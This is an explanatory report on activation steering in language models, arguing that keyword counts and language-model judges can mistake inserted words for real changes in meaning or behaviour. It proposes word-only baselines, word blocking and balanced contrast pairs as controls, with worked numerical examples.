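# How keyword counts and language-model judges can mistake inserted words for successful steering

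## What a steering experiment claims and how it is scored

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to the model's internal state while it generates text, without changing its weights or the prompt. Some researchers use it to control a model, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests more often. Others use it to study how a model works. If adding a vector for honesty makes the answers more honest, the model presumably contains something that represents honesty and influences its answers. Both uses require measuring whether the output moved toward the concept. Researchers usually count words that belong to the concept, run a topic classifier, or prompt a second language model to rate the answers. Each of these scores can rise just because the steered model uses the concept's words more often, even if what it argues or decides stays the same.

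### From internal state to next word

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has a vector of numbers that every layer reads and adds its own result to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model starts with for that token) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Steering relies on this, because a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 13 reaches the later layers just as layer 13's own output does.

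After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. The model computes these probabilities the same way whether the next word is part of a considered verdict or a stray adjective. *interpreting GPT*, a blog post about reading a model's intermediate states, uses the largest GPT-2 model as its running example. That model's residual stream has 1,600 numbers per position, and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

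### Building the vector and adding it

To find a vector for a concept, researchers start from contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that should differ only in that concept. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used a single pair at a time, such as the prompts "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on both prompts, recorded the residual stream at one layer, and subtracted one recording from the other. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. The two texts in each of their pairs contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and one text ends in "A" for consent while the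 other ends in "B" for refusal.

The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

Here mean(positive) is the average residual stream, at a chosen layer, over the texts that show the concept, and mean(negative) is the same average over the texts on the other side. While the model generates its answer, the experimenter replaces the residual stream h at that layer:

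h ← h + αv

The factor α is the steering strength. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the positive texts average (4, 1) while the negative texts average (1, 2). Then v = (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1), and steering at α = 2 changes a state of (0, 5) to (0, 5) + 2(3, −1) = (6, 3). A negative α moves the state in the opposite direction.

Values of α from different papers are not directly comparable. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference by numbers such as 1 or 2. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) first rescales v to the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the state it modifies. The procedure has also become cheap. For that paper, a language model wrote matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, with 1,000 stories for each side, at about $0.48 per pair.

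Scherbakov and colleagues tested 1,035 of the pairs on 24 prompts each, in both directions and at three strengths. If every prompt went through every setting, that makes about 149,000 answers for each layer of each model, too many for people to read. So they used a judge, a language model prompted to score another model's output against a rubric. Using a scheme adapted from the steering benchmark AxBench, it rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept was present, how relevant the answer was and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. At the best settings, the three models averaged between 1.18 and 1.27. Panickssery and colleagues had used GPT-4 in a similar way, on a scale from 1 to 10, alongside a test on 50 new multiple-choice questions in the same format as those used to build the vector.

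### Mention, expression and behaviour

An answer can change at three levels, and a score may reflect a change at any of them. The first is mention, where the concept's words appear. The second is expression, where the text conveys the concept, with or without those words. The third is behaviour, where the model's choices or actions follow the concept.

In an invented example, an experimenter steers a model toward caution, then gives it a prompt from someone with $20,000 in savings who asks whether to put all of it into a friend's new restaurant. The last two columns show how many times the model uses the words *prudent*, *careful*, *cautious*, *caution*, *risk* and *risky*, and the amount it recommends investing.

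| What steering changed | Answer | Caution words | Sum recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no steering) | Yes. Your friend knows the trade, and chances like this are rare. Put in the full $20,000. | 0 | $20,000 |
| Mention | A prudent investor is careful about risk, and caution matters in any risky venture. With that careful, cautious outlook, put in the full $20,000. | 7 | $20,000 |
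| Expression | Plenty of restaurants close early, and if this one did you would have nothing left for the rent. Think hard about that. Still, put in the full $20,000. | 0 | $20,000 |
| Behaviour | Put in $2,000 and leave the rest in the bank. | 0 | $2,000 |

The only answer that scores points on a keyword count is one that gives the same advice as before, so the answer that would have saved the person's money scores zero. Advice is also a fairly mild form of behaviour. If the model had access to the account, the experiment should score whether it transferred the money.

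In real experiments too, steering can work at one level and not at another. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares vectors from several sources. Vectors built from descriptions of a disposition changed how models described themselves but did not reliably make them take more risks. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed those choices but had only a weak effect on the self-descriptions. Using a questionnaire to judge the vectors' effect on behavior would therefore have overrated some and underrated others.

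Steering can change what a model does as well as what it says. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that an altruism vector raised the amount a model gave away in the Dictator Game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum, from $15 on average to as much as $55. At high steering strengths, though, the model's stated reasoning and its final choice sometimes disagreed, which is a reason to record the choice directly rather than infer it from the surrounding text.

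Published claims do not always distinguish these levels. Scherbakov and colleagues show a model writing a short social-media post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. Without steering, the post says that hard work makes it possible. With steering toward helplessness, it calls social mobility an illusion. This is clearly more than mention, because the post now argues the opposite. The caption presents the example as a change in behaviour, but in this report's terms it is a change in expression, because the prompt invited an opinion and nothing further depended on which one the model gave. Their separate experiment on jailbreak attacks (inputs designed to get past a model's refusals) comes closer to behaviour. Steering suppressed harmful outputs during these attacks without making the models refuse harmless requests more often.

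### Two explanations of a higher score

If the caution score goes up after steering, the vector may have strengthened an internal representation of caution that the model now acts on. Or the vector may just have made the model more likely to write words such as *careful*. This second case is called lexical injection, where steering makes certain words more likely without the change in meaning or behaviour that the experimenter claims.

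Under either explanation, the vector caused the rise, so the result will replicate and pass a significance test. A random vector of the same length, which is a common control, will probably not produce the rise, because it has no particular tendency to favour the word *careful*. These checks are worth doing because they rule out noise and general disturbance of the model, but they don't distinguish between the two explanations, which can both be partly true of one vector.

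In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed a similar problem with answer letters instead of words. They built vectors from multiple-choice items in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original letters, the effect on the log-likelihood margin between the two contrasted answers was 4.63, which could have come from favouring either a letter or its meaning. After one reassignment, the effect was still 3.07 when measured by the original letters, but −0.97 when measured by the meanings, slightly in the wrong direction. The original gain had therefore looked like control over a social judgement when the effect mainly followed the letters. On a different dataset the effect followed the meanings, so each vector and task has to be tested.

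The difference matters most when researchers offer steering as causal evidence. A probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states, can show that a concept is readable from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering is meant to test whether the model does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, if intervening along a direction consistently changes the target behaviour, that is evidence that the corresponding representation causally influences the behaviour. This reasoning is sound only if the experiment measures the target behaviour, which a count of caution words does not do.

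*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point in terms of causal inference. An intervention supports a claim about how an edit affects a chosen metric on the prompts tested. If adding a vector raises the refusal rate, one may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under those conditions, but not yet that this is the model's refusal mechanism. The paper uses the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that the available measurements cannot distinguish. When the only measurement is a word count, "the model acts on a representation of caution" and "the model writes *careful* more often" belong to the same class. Distinguishing them takes a measurement for which they predict different results, such as the sum recommended in the restaurant example, rather than more prompts of the same kind.

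A developer who mistakes a vector for the model's representation of honesty might use it to monitor for lies and end up detecting text about honesty instead.

### When words are the target

Sometimes steering aims only to make certain words or symbols appear more often, and then counting them is a valid measure. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists uses of steering, including making answers contain more emoji and making them more likely to mention a particular entity.

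Turner and colleagues tested topic steering with a vector for weddings, scoring completions by whether they contained any of nine words, including *bride*, *groom* and *honeymoon*. With steering at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained at least one of these words, compared with about 2% without steering. They claimed that the model now discussed weddings, and the presence of these words is good evidence for that. It would not be evidence that the model had come to favour marriage, since a tirade against marriage would use the same vocabulary.

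In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) set out to make a model replace one word with another. To turn *treasury* into *bank*, they contrast two prompts from a guessing game. One gives the clues *money, finance, teller, account*, and the other gives *money, finance, bonds, reserve*. Automatic filters discard clue lists that give the answer away. For the opening "The government moved public reserves to the", the unsteered model continued with "treasury for safekeeping" and the steered model with "bank for safekeeping", which is the word change the method is meant to produce.

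Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler vector, made by subtracting one word's input embedding from the other's. On the same opening, it produced "bank of the river, away from the rising flood", which contains the right word in the wrong sense. A keyword count would miss this error. Since they claim control over word senses, they had a judge rate the completions from 0 to 2. On openings that already suggested the target word, their own vectors averaged 1.28 and the embedding vectors averaged 0.43.

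Wang and colleagues then apply the method to refusal and honesty, using vectors built from clue lists for the words *refusal* and *honest*. The judge's score for honesty rose from 0.39 to 1.54 on prompts in which a user makes a leading claim. They rightly call these behavioural results preliminary, since success at swapping nouns is weak evidence about whether a model corrects people who are wrong. It is easiest to claim more than the measure shows when the same method is used to build vectors for both swapping nouns and changing behaviour.

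### Where the confusion enters

Words can stand in for meaning at two points in an experiment, the first of which is extraction. Panickssery and colleagues argue that varying only the answer option within a pair cancels out other confounding variables. Subtraction cancels whatever is identical on both sides, and averaging over many pairs shrinks random differences. Neither removes a surface difference, meaning a systematic difference between the two sides other than the concept. The difference within pair i can be written as c + s + eᵢ, where c comes from the concept, s comes from a surface difference shared by all pairs, and eᵢ is noise. As the number of pairs grows, the average approaches c + s. If the cautious texts all contain *careful* and the others never do, ten thousand pairs will give a very precise estimate of a vector that includes a component for *careful*. Wang and colleagues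 name length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as ways the two sides often differ in practice.

A keyword list or a lenient judge can also reward an output for merely mentioning a concept, even if the vector came from well-matched texts. Faults in extraction and scoring also hide each other. A vector that makes the model write *careful* will do very well if the score counts that word, and the result then looks like confirmation that the extraction worked.

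The checks therefore follow the order of the experiment. They start with how an added vector raises a word's logit, because this mechanism provides the word-only baseline, a comparison condition that raises the probability of the concept's words and changes nothing else. The next checks cover the wording of the contrast pairs and the word content of the resulting direction, then the keyword count or classifier, then the judge. Transfer tests follow, which keep the vector fixed while changing the wording, labels, language or task. The last checks cover the scoring of decisions and actions.

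## How an added vector inserts words, and a comparison that does only that

### The direct effect on a word's logit

An added vector changes word probabilities even if no later layer responds to it. The residual stream still carries the vector to the unembedding matrix. Let w_z be that matrix's row for token z, and leave out the later layers and the normalisation step, which rescales the final vector before unembedding. Without steering, the token's logit is the dot product w_z · h. With steering, it is

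w_z · (h + αv) = w_z · h + α(w_z · v)

Steering therefore shifts the logit by α(w_z · v). This shift does not depend on h, so it is the same at every position and for every prompt. In the earlier two-number example, v was (3, −1) and α was 2. If the row for *careful* is (0.4, 0.2), then w_z · v = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and its logit rises by 2. If the row for *bold* is (−0.1, 0.3), then w_z · v = −0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6, and its logit falls by 1.2.

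If the other logits stay fixed, raising a word's logit by 2 multiplies its odds by e² ≈ 7.4. (The odds are the probability that the word comes next divided by the probability that it does not.) Suppose *careful* has a probability of 0.001 at each position of a 200-token answer. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Steering raises the probability per position to about 0.0073 and the chance of at least one appearance to about 77%. For a list of six such words, the expected count rises from 1.2 to about 8.5 per answer. These figures treat positions as independent, which they are not, but they show that a small increase in logits can greatly raise a keyword score.

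A real steering vector shifts every logit in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a word becomes more likely only if its logit rises more than those of the other likely words.

Normalisation limits the shift because it keeps the length of the final vector roughly constant however large α becomes. As α grows, the added vector makes up more of that length. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in a standard transformer, the logits converge to the unembedding of the normalised steering vector alone. At very high strengths, the output therefore stops depending on the prompt, and only the vector's direct effect on the logits remains. At α = 200, the ten most probable next tokens included *happiness*, *ecstatic* and *laughter* when steering toward joy, and *cardiovascular*, *clinical*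 and *patients* when steering toward medicine.

### What later layers and later words add

At ordinary strengths the layers after the injection point matter too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final state as

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers write in the steered run. These layers read the changed stream, so they write something different from what they would have written without steering. If v carries information about caution, a later layer might use it in working out what to recommend, and steering could change a decision in this way. But later layers can also turn v into a push toward *careful*, even if v has no overlap with that word's unembedding row. A small value of w_z · v at the injection layer therefore does not exclude lexical injection.

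The later a vector is added, the fewer layers remain to process it, and after the last layer only normalisation and unembedding are left. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. In the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. It worked much like token substitution, since its largest effect was to make *To* more probable, mainly as the first word of the answer. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, starting the answer with *To* did even better than last-layer steering. This is probably because the last-layer vector is still added after the first word, so it also disturbs the later steps.

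However, injecting a vector early does not prevent it from inserting words. Turner and colleagues added their wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL and counted wedding words. The vector was already effective at the first layer, most effective at layer 6, and less effective after that. On this measure, the many layers after the injection point helped the words appear.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector to see which tokens the vector makes more likely. The target token's weight under this lens predicted which concepts were steerable, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The derivation above implies that we should expect such a correlation when success means that the target token becomes more likely. It would be more surprising if the same weight predicted changes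 in decisions.

Inserted words also affect the text that follows them. Each word a language model generates depends on the words before it, so an answer that opens with "Be careful" is likely to continue with a warning. The mathematics result may be an example, since promoting one opening word was associated with better performance on whole problems. An intervention that directly changes only word probabilities can therefore change expression and even behaviour. The three levels of outcome remain distinct, but a change at one can cause a change at the next.

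Running the steered model over existing text measures word promotion without this feedback. Turner and colleagues did this with 500 web documents, about 500,000 tokens, and compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models gave to each token. Since the text was fixed, no inserted word could influence what came after it. The tokens with the largest average gains were mostly wedding words, while the tokens with the largest losses had no obvious theme. The vector therefore made wedding words more likely directly, not only by first shifting the text toward weddings.

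### A theory in which concepts are sets of words

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* mainly studies how word probabilities change with steering strength. Its theory strongly simplifies language by dividing the vocabulary into disjoint sets and treating each set as one concept. For example, lower-case letters could be one concept and capitals another. Every context contains tokens from a single concept, and only that concept affects the probabilities of the next token. A token is more probable after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other. The theory also assumes that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly and has no layers between the steered state and the unembedding.

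The central quantity is the log-odds M(z) of a token. It is the average log-probability of z over the contexts that show the target concept, minus the same average over the contexts on the other side:

M(z) = mean over positive contexts of log p(z | c) − mean over negative contexts of log p(z | c)

If *careful* is typically 7.4 times as probable after cautious text as after the contrasting text, then M = ln 7.4 ≈ 2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering with the difference of means changes the probability of each token to

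p(z | c) · exp(αM(z)) / S

where S is the sum of the numerators over the whole vocabulary. This is the formula for adding αM(z) to each token's logit. M(z) is positive for every token in the target set and zero or negative for every other token. In this theory, then, steering is word promotion by construction.

The formula also implies that as α grows, the probability of most concept words rises, peaks and then falls. A token's probability rises as long as its M(z) is above the average M over the model's current output distribution. Steering moves probability toward high-M tokens, which raises that average, and once the average passes the token's M(z), the token's probability starts to fall. Only the tokens with the highest M in the vocabulary keep gaining probability throughout.

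In an invented example with two caution words, *careful* starts at 1% with M = 2, *prudent* starts at 0.1% with M = 3, and all other tokens have M = 0.

| α | *careful* | *prudent* | All other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 1.9% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 61.7% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 15.4% | 84.1% | 0.5% |

The combined probability of the two words keeps rising as α increases, following an S-shaped curve. A keyword count that included *careful* but not *prudent* would fall between α = 3 and α = 4, although by then the model would be writing *prudent* at almost every position.

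Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on 12 concepts and eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The rise and fall of individual tokens appeared consistently. The S-shaped curve for the whole concept held more often than not, and fitted worst when early layers were steered. They drew these curves with a judge that was instructed to accept any word linked to the concept and that sometimes classified merely sad text as evil, so the curves are weak evidence about the text's meaning.

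They call their assumption about contexts and concepts "not realistic in practice", because abstract concepts rarely correspond to a definite set of tokens. When they steered at the final layer, the tokens that came to dominate at high strength were generally those with extreme log-odds, as the theory predicts. This was generally not true at intermediate layers, probably because of the missing term R(α).

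The S-shaped curve alone cannot show that steering works through words. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the same curve by assuming that each concept has its own direction in the model's internal state, and that steering shifts the log-odds of one concept against another in proportion to its strength. A linear change in log-odds gives an S-shaped change in probability whether a word or an idea becomes more probable. Distinguishing the two accounts requires an experiment that changes the words separately.

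### Building the word-only baseline

In the word-only baseline, the experimenter adds a fixed bias b to the logits of the concept words at every generation step, samples as usual, and leaves the residual stream unchanged. The experimenter should choose b so that these words appear as often as they do in the steered answers. If the baseline then gets the same concept score as steering, the score is no evidence that steering did more than insert words.

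The list of biased words should include more than the scoring keywords, because a judge may respond to *wary* even if the keyword count doesn't include it. A safer list adds the concept-related words that are more frequent in steered than in unsteered answers to some practice prompts. Most tokenisers treat *careful*, *Careful* and *careful* with a preceding space as separate tokens, and each needs the bias.

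Suppose the listed words make up 2 of every 1,000 tokens without steering and 12 of every 1,000 with it. A first guess for b is the difference in log-odds:

b = ln(0.012 / 0.988) − ln(0.002 / 0.998) ≈ 1.8

This would be exact if the words were equally probable at every position, but real probabilities are uneven. In an extreme case, the words have a probability of 0.4 at one position in 200 and zero at the others. The average is still 2 per 1,000, but a bias of 1.8 raises the 0.4 only to about 0.8, so the average rises to 4 per 1,000 instead of 12. Using a word also changes the chance that the model will use it again. The experimenter therefore has to generate answers at several values of b, using different prompts from those in the final test, and pick the value that matches the steered frequency.

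It is better to match the average number of concept words than the share of answers that contain at least one, because the share quickly levels off. In the six-word example above, it rises from 70% to almost 100%, and a further doubling of the count would barely change it.

A crude bias can also put words where they make no sense, and steering would then beat the baseline only because its sentences are better. One remedy is to apply the bias only to tokens that already have a reasonably high probability at that position. Comparing the concept ratings separately also helps, because a harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency is zero when any one rating is zero. A baseline that matches steering on the concept can therefore still get a lower overall score because of poor fluency.

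If steering matches the baseline's score, the words were enough to produce that score, though steering may have worked in some other way. If steering scores higher at equal word frequency, the listed words alone are not enough to produce its score, but the difference might still come from words missing from the list or from better placement of the same words.

### How well promoting tokens can score

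*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAI, a method that controls a text's style only by promoting tokens, which it chooses using a table of scores. To build the table, SWAI uses a labelled collection of texts to compute a log-odds score for how much more often each token occurs in the target class than in the other classes. It divides this score by its standard error so that rare tokens do not dominate. At each step of generation, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable next tokens, picks the 50 with the highest table scores and adds 1.5 to their logits. This makes each of the 50 about 4.5 times as probable relative to the tokens that get no bias.

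SWAI was tested with the base model Llama 3.1 8B on reading level and politeness, each with three classes. GPT-4o was the judge.

| Task | Prompting | SWAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading level | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Politeness | 56.7% | 77.2% |

The figures give the share of texts that the judge assigned to the intended class. Prompting is a weak baseline here because a base model isn't trained to follow instructions. The SWAI scores are still high for a method that uses only a lookup table. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as a second judge, the reading-level accuracy was 85.2%. Three human annotators also recognised the intended level in most cases, from 63% for intermediate texts to 78% for elementary ones.

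Two controls tested whether the contents of the table mattered. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points on reading level and by 25 to 36 points on politeness. It fell further when they used the table of a different class, dropping from 91.7% to 9.5% on elementary texts with a flipped table. They conclude that SWAI steers in a specific direction and does not merely disturb the vocabulary, and the results support this. But lexical injection alone should produce the same pattern, since inserting the right words should work better than inserting random or opposite ones. Equivalent controls on a steering vector therefore could not show that the vector changed more than words.

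The politeness result also shows why a judge may reward token promotion. The highest-scoring polite tokens in the table include *Thanks*, *please*, *Would* and *could*. The judge's instructions list gratitude, *please* and phrasing with *could* or *would* as signs of politeness. Rewarding these words can be correct, because a polite request largely consists of such phrases. Simple vocabulary likewise helps make a text easy to read. The same reasoning does not apply to caution with money, where the advice matters more than the phrasing.

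SWAI also changes more than word choice. For elementary texts, the full stop has the second-highest score in the table, and for advanced texts the comma, *which* and *while* score highly. Promoting full stops makes short sentences more likely, so a bias on single tokens can alter the structure of a text. A word-only baseline should therefore promote only words that name or describe the concept. Otherwise it becomes a second steering method, and a vector's losing to it would be little evidence of lexical injection. An and colleagues did not compare SWAI with activation steering or match its word frequencies to anything, so their results set no baseline for a particular vector. They do show that an intervention on tokens alone can get a high score from a judge.

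### Steering with the words held down

The converse experiment applies the steering vector and blocks the concept words. The simplest version sets the logits of these words to a very large negative number, so the model cannot choose them. Unsteered answers need the same block, because blocking words can change an answer even without steering. If steering still changes the outcome, the blocked words were not necessary for the effect.

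Blocking the words completely can make the model switch to synonyms outside the list, spell a blocked word from smaller pieces, write awkward sentences, or fail to express a thought that requires the word. A steering effect that survives blocking is therefore more informative than one that disappears, which is ambiguous, especially if the outcome is a decision rather than prose. A gentler version uses a negative bias to return the words to their unsteered frequency without forbidding them.

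Together with the word-only baseline, this gives four conditions. The numbers below are invented, for the earlier restaurant example.

| Condition | Caution words per 1,000 tokens | Judged caution (0 to 2) | Average sum recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 2 | 0.4 | $14,000 |
| Word bias only | 12 | 1.1 | $13,800 |
| Steering, words held down | 2 | 0.6 | $13,700 |
| Steering | 12 | 1.3 | $13,500 |

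Raising the word frequency from 2 to 12 adds 0.7 to the judged caution score, with or without the steering vector. The vector adds only 0.2 at either word frequency, and the recommended sum barely changes. A steering paper that reported only the top and bottom rows would show the caution score more than tripling. If the vector had changed the advice, the recommended sum would be much lower in both steering rows, regardless of word frequency.

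A related approach edits the vector instead of the output. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which studies vectors that may act only by favouring an answer label, proposes removing the part of the vector that points along the unembedding directions. For a single word with row w, the edited vector is

v′ = v − ((w · v) / (w · w)) w

With v = (3, −1) and w = (0.4, 0.2), this gives v′ = (3, −1) − 5(0.4, 0.2) = (1, −2). The dot product of v′ with w is 0, so the direct shift to *careful* is gone. Later layers can still convert v′ into a push toward the word, so the experimenter has to check how often the word appears in the output. The edit may also remove useful information if the model represents the meaning of caution partly along w.

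### Random vectors of the same length

A random control vector should be as long as the steering vector, since a longer vector disturbs the model more whatever its direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) rescales all of its steering vectors, including the random ones, to the length of one reference vector at the same layer. In a related control that removes a direction from the internal state, it also checks that the random direction has a cosine of less than 0.03 with the one under study. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

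Random vectors nearly always pass such a check, because the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. This is also why they insert so few concept words. With GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.025. Suppose a steering vector has a cosine of 0.25 with the row for *careful* and raises that word's logit by 2, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. By the direct path, a random vector of the same length would typically move the logit by only about 0.2, up or down, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.2.

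*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into its score. AI agents look for a direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT that matches a given concept. They choose from 131,072 directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal states into many separate features. A GPT-4o judge rates from 0 to 4 how relevant the model's answers are to the concept. The steering score takes the average rating with the chosen direction and subtracts the higher of two control averages, one without steering and one with a random direction of the same length. The difference is then divided by 4 and multiplied by 100. Directions selected by human experts scored 57.75, a gain of about 2.3 rating points over the higher control. The best agent scored 31.47, a gain of about 1.3 points.

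Comparing with the higher of the two controls is stricter than comparing with unsteered text alone, because it removes any gain that a disturbance of that size would produce. It does not remove gains that come from vocabulary. This matters little for some of the benchmark's concepts, such as writing in Portuguese, which consist largely of word choice. But for a concept such as honesty or caution, a direction that only inserts words could get the same score.

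Random vectors are most useful for showing how much steering of a given size damages the text. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), coherence stayed flat at low strengths of random steering and then gradually fell. The paper also tested steering with only the bias component of its method, a correction that is included in its steering vectors and represents no chosen concept. Coherence rose at first, and at a high strength almost every text contained a proper noun. A single control vector can thus make certain words more common, so it helps to use several random vectors and count the concept words in their output too.

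## Writing contrast pairs that differ in meaning and not in wording

Subtracting one side of the contrast pairs from the other leaves any systematic difference in wording in the vector. The more regularly a word appears with the concept, the more of that word ends up in the vector.

### How much of a word ends up in the vector

Suppose the internal state for a text is a sum:

h = h₀ + xc + yt

Here h₀ is what the two texts of a pair share, c is the contribution of the concept, and t is the contribution of a token such as *careful*. The number x is +1 in the text that shows the concept and −1 in the other text. Likewise, y is +1 in a text with the token and −1 in a text without it. When the positive text has the token and the negative text lacks it, their difference is 2c + 2t. When the negative text has it instead, the difference is 2c − 2t. If the token goes with the concept in a share p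 of the pairs, the average is

v = p(2c + 2t) + (1 − p)(2c − 2t) = 2c + 2(2p − 1)t

The last column of this table assumes that c and t are equally long and at right angles.

| Share p | Vector | Cosine between v and c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2c + 2t | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 2c + t | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 2c | 1.00 |

Answer letters fit this scheme exactly, since each pair has A on one side and B on the other. An ordinary word can also appear in both texts of a pair or in neither. If it appears in a fraction a of the positive texts and a fraction b of the negative ones, the coefficient of t is 2(a − b). For example, if 30% of the cautious texts and 10% of the others contain *careful*, the result is 2c + 0.4t.

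Adding more pairs only reduces the scatter around this average. At p = 0.75, the coefficient of t averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.55 across random samples of 10 pairs and about 0.05 across samples of 1,000.

### Crossing the concept with the wording

To get p = 0.5, the experimenter combines each version of the concept with each version of the wording. For the restaurant question, that takes four texts:

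| Advice | With *careful* | Without *careful* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | Your friend is a careful cook. Put in $2,000 and keep the rest. | Your friend is a gifted cook. Put in $2,000 and keep the rest. |
| Bold | Your friend is a careful cook. Put in the full $20,000 this week. | Your friend is a gifted cook. Put in the full $20,000 this week. |

Subtracting the average of the bold row from the average of the cautious row gives 2c, because half of each row contains *careful* and the word's contribution cancels. Subtracting the right column's average from the left column's gives 2t, a vector for the word alone. Steering with this vector is a useful comparison and requires no extra writing.

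Crossing one word does not balance the others. Every cautious text in the table contains *keep*, *rest* and the smaller sum. Rewording the advice solves this for *keep* and *rest*, but balancing the sums requires including questions whose cautious answer is the larger number, such as how large an emergency fund should be.

Tossing a coin for each pair balances a token only approximately. The coefficient of t typically differs from zero by about 0.63 with 10 pairs and by about 0.13 with 250. This imbalance can matter if t is much longer than c, which is plausible when the experimenter records the state right at the answer letter. Giving each letter to exactly half of the pairs avoids the problem.

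The formula also assumes that a token adds the same t to every text, but *careful* in "a careful cook" may affect the internal state differently from *careful* in a warning. An interaction term, xyi, represents such cases. The difference between cautious and bold texts is then 2c + 2i when both contain the word and 2c − 2i when neither does. If c = (1, 0) and i = (0, 1), the two differences are (2, 2) and (2, −2), which are perpendicular. The crossed design averages them to (2, 0), which is 45 degrees from both. An experimenter can detect this kind of interaction by extracting one vector from the texts with the word and another from the texts without it, then computing the cosine between them.

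### Answer letters, Yes and No

Balanced pairs can still produce a vector whose effect depends on the answer format. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied 40 datasets, most with 1,000 model-written questions about a single trait. They used 40% of each dataset to extract the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test it. Each question offered options A and B, and in many datasets the options were *Yes* and *No*. The researchers randomised which letter and which word stood for the trait, so each combination appeared equally often in the extraction data, and p in the formula was 0.5 for both the letter and the word.

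For each test question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They measured this gap at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. They call the slope of this line steerability. A negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the trait.

In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. When Tan and colleagues split the questions by which letter or word stood for the trait, the average slope often differed greatly between the groups. The two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, were generally easier to steer toward *Yes* than toward *No*. Neither letter was generally easier to steer toward. Steering worked better when the trait's answer was B on a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals, and when it was A on one about self-awareness. Letter and word together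 accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the slope averages 2 when the trait's answer is A and −1 when it is B, with equally many questions of each. The overall average is 0.5, which could be mistaken for a modest success. If the variance within each group is 1, the letter accounts for 1.5² / (1.5² + 1) ≈ 69% of the total variance.

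If the effects of letter and meaning added up, balancing would have removed the letter from the vector. The remaining dependence on the letter could come from an interaction between the two, or from later layers that convert the same vector into an A more readily than into a B. Tan and colleagues point out that adjusting the logits to remove a model's general bias toward A would not help, because that shifts the line without changing its slope. Researchers who use multiple-choice pairs should therefore report the slope for each letter and each word separately. Another option is to build the vector from successes and failures that share an output label.

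The average slopes of the two models had a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. So how well a vector works seems to depend largely on the contrast pairs, which the experimenter can change.

### Stable vectors from different prompts

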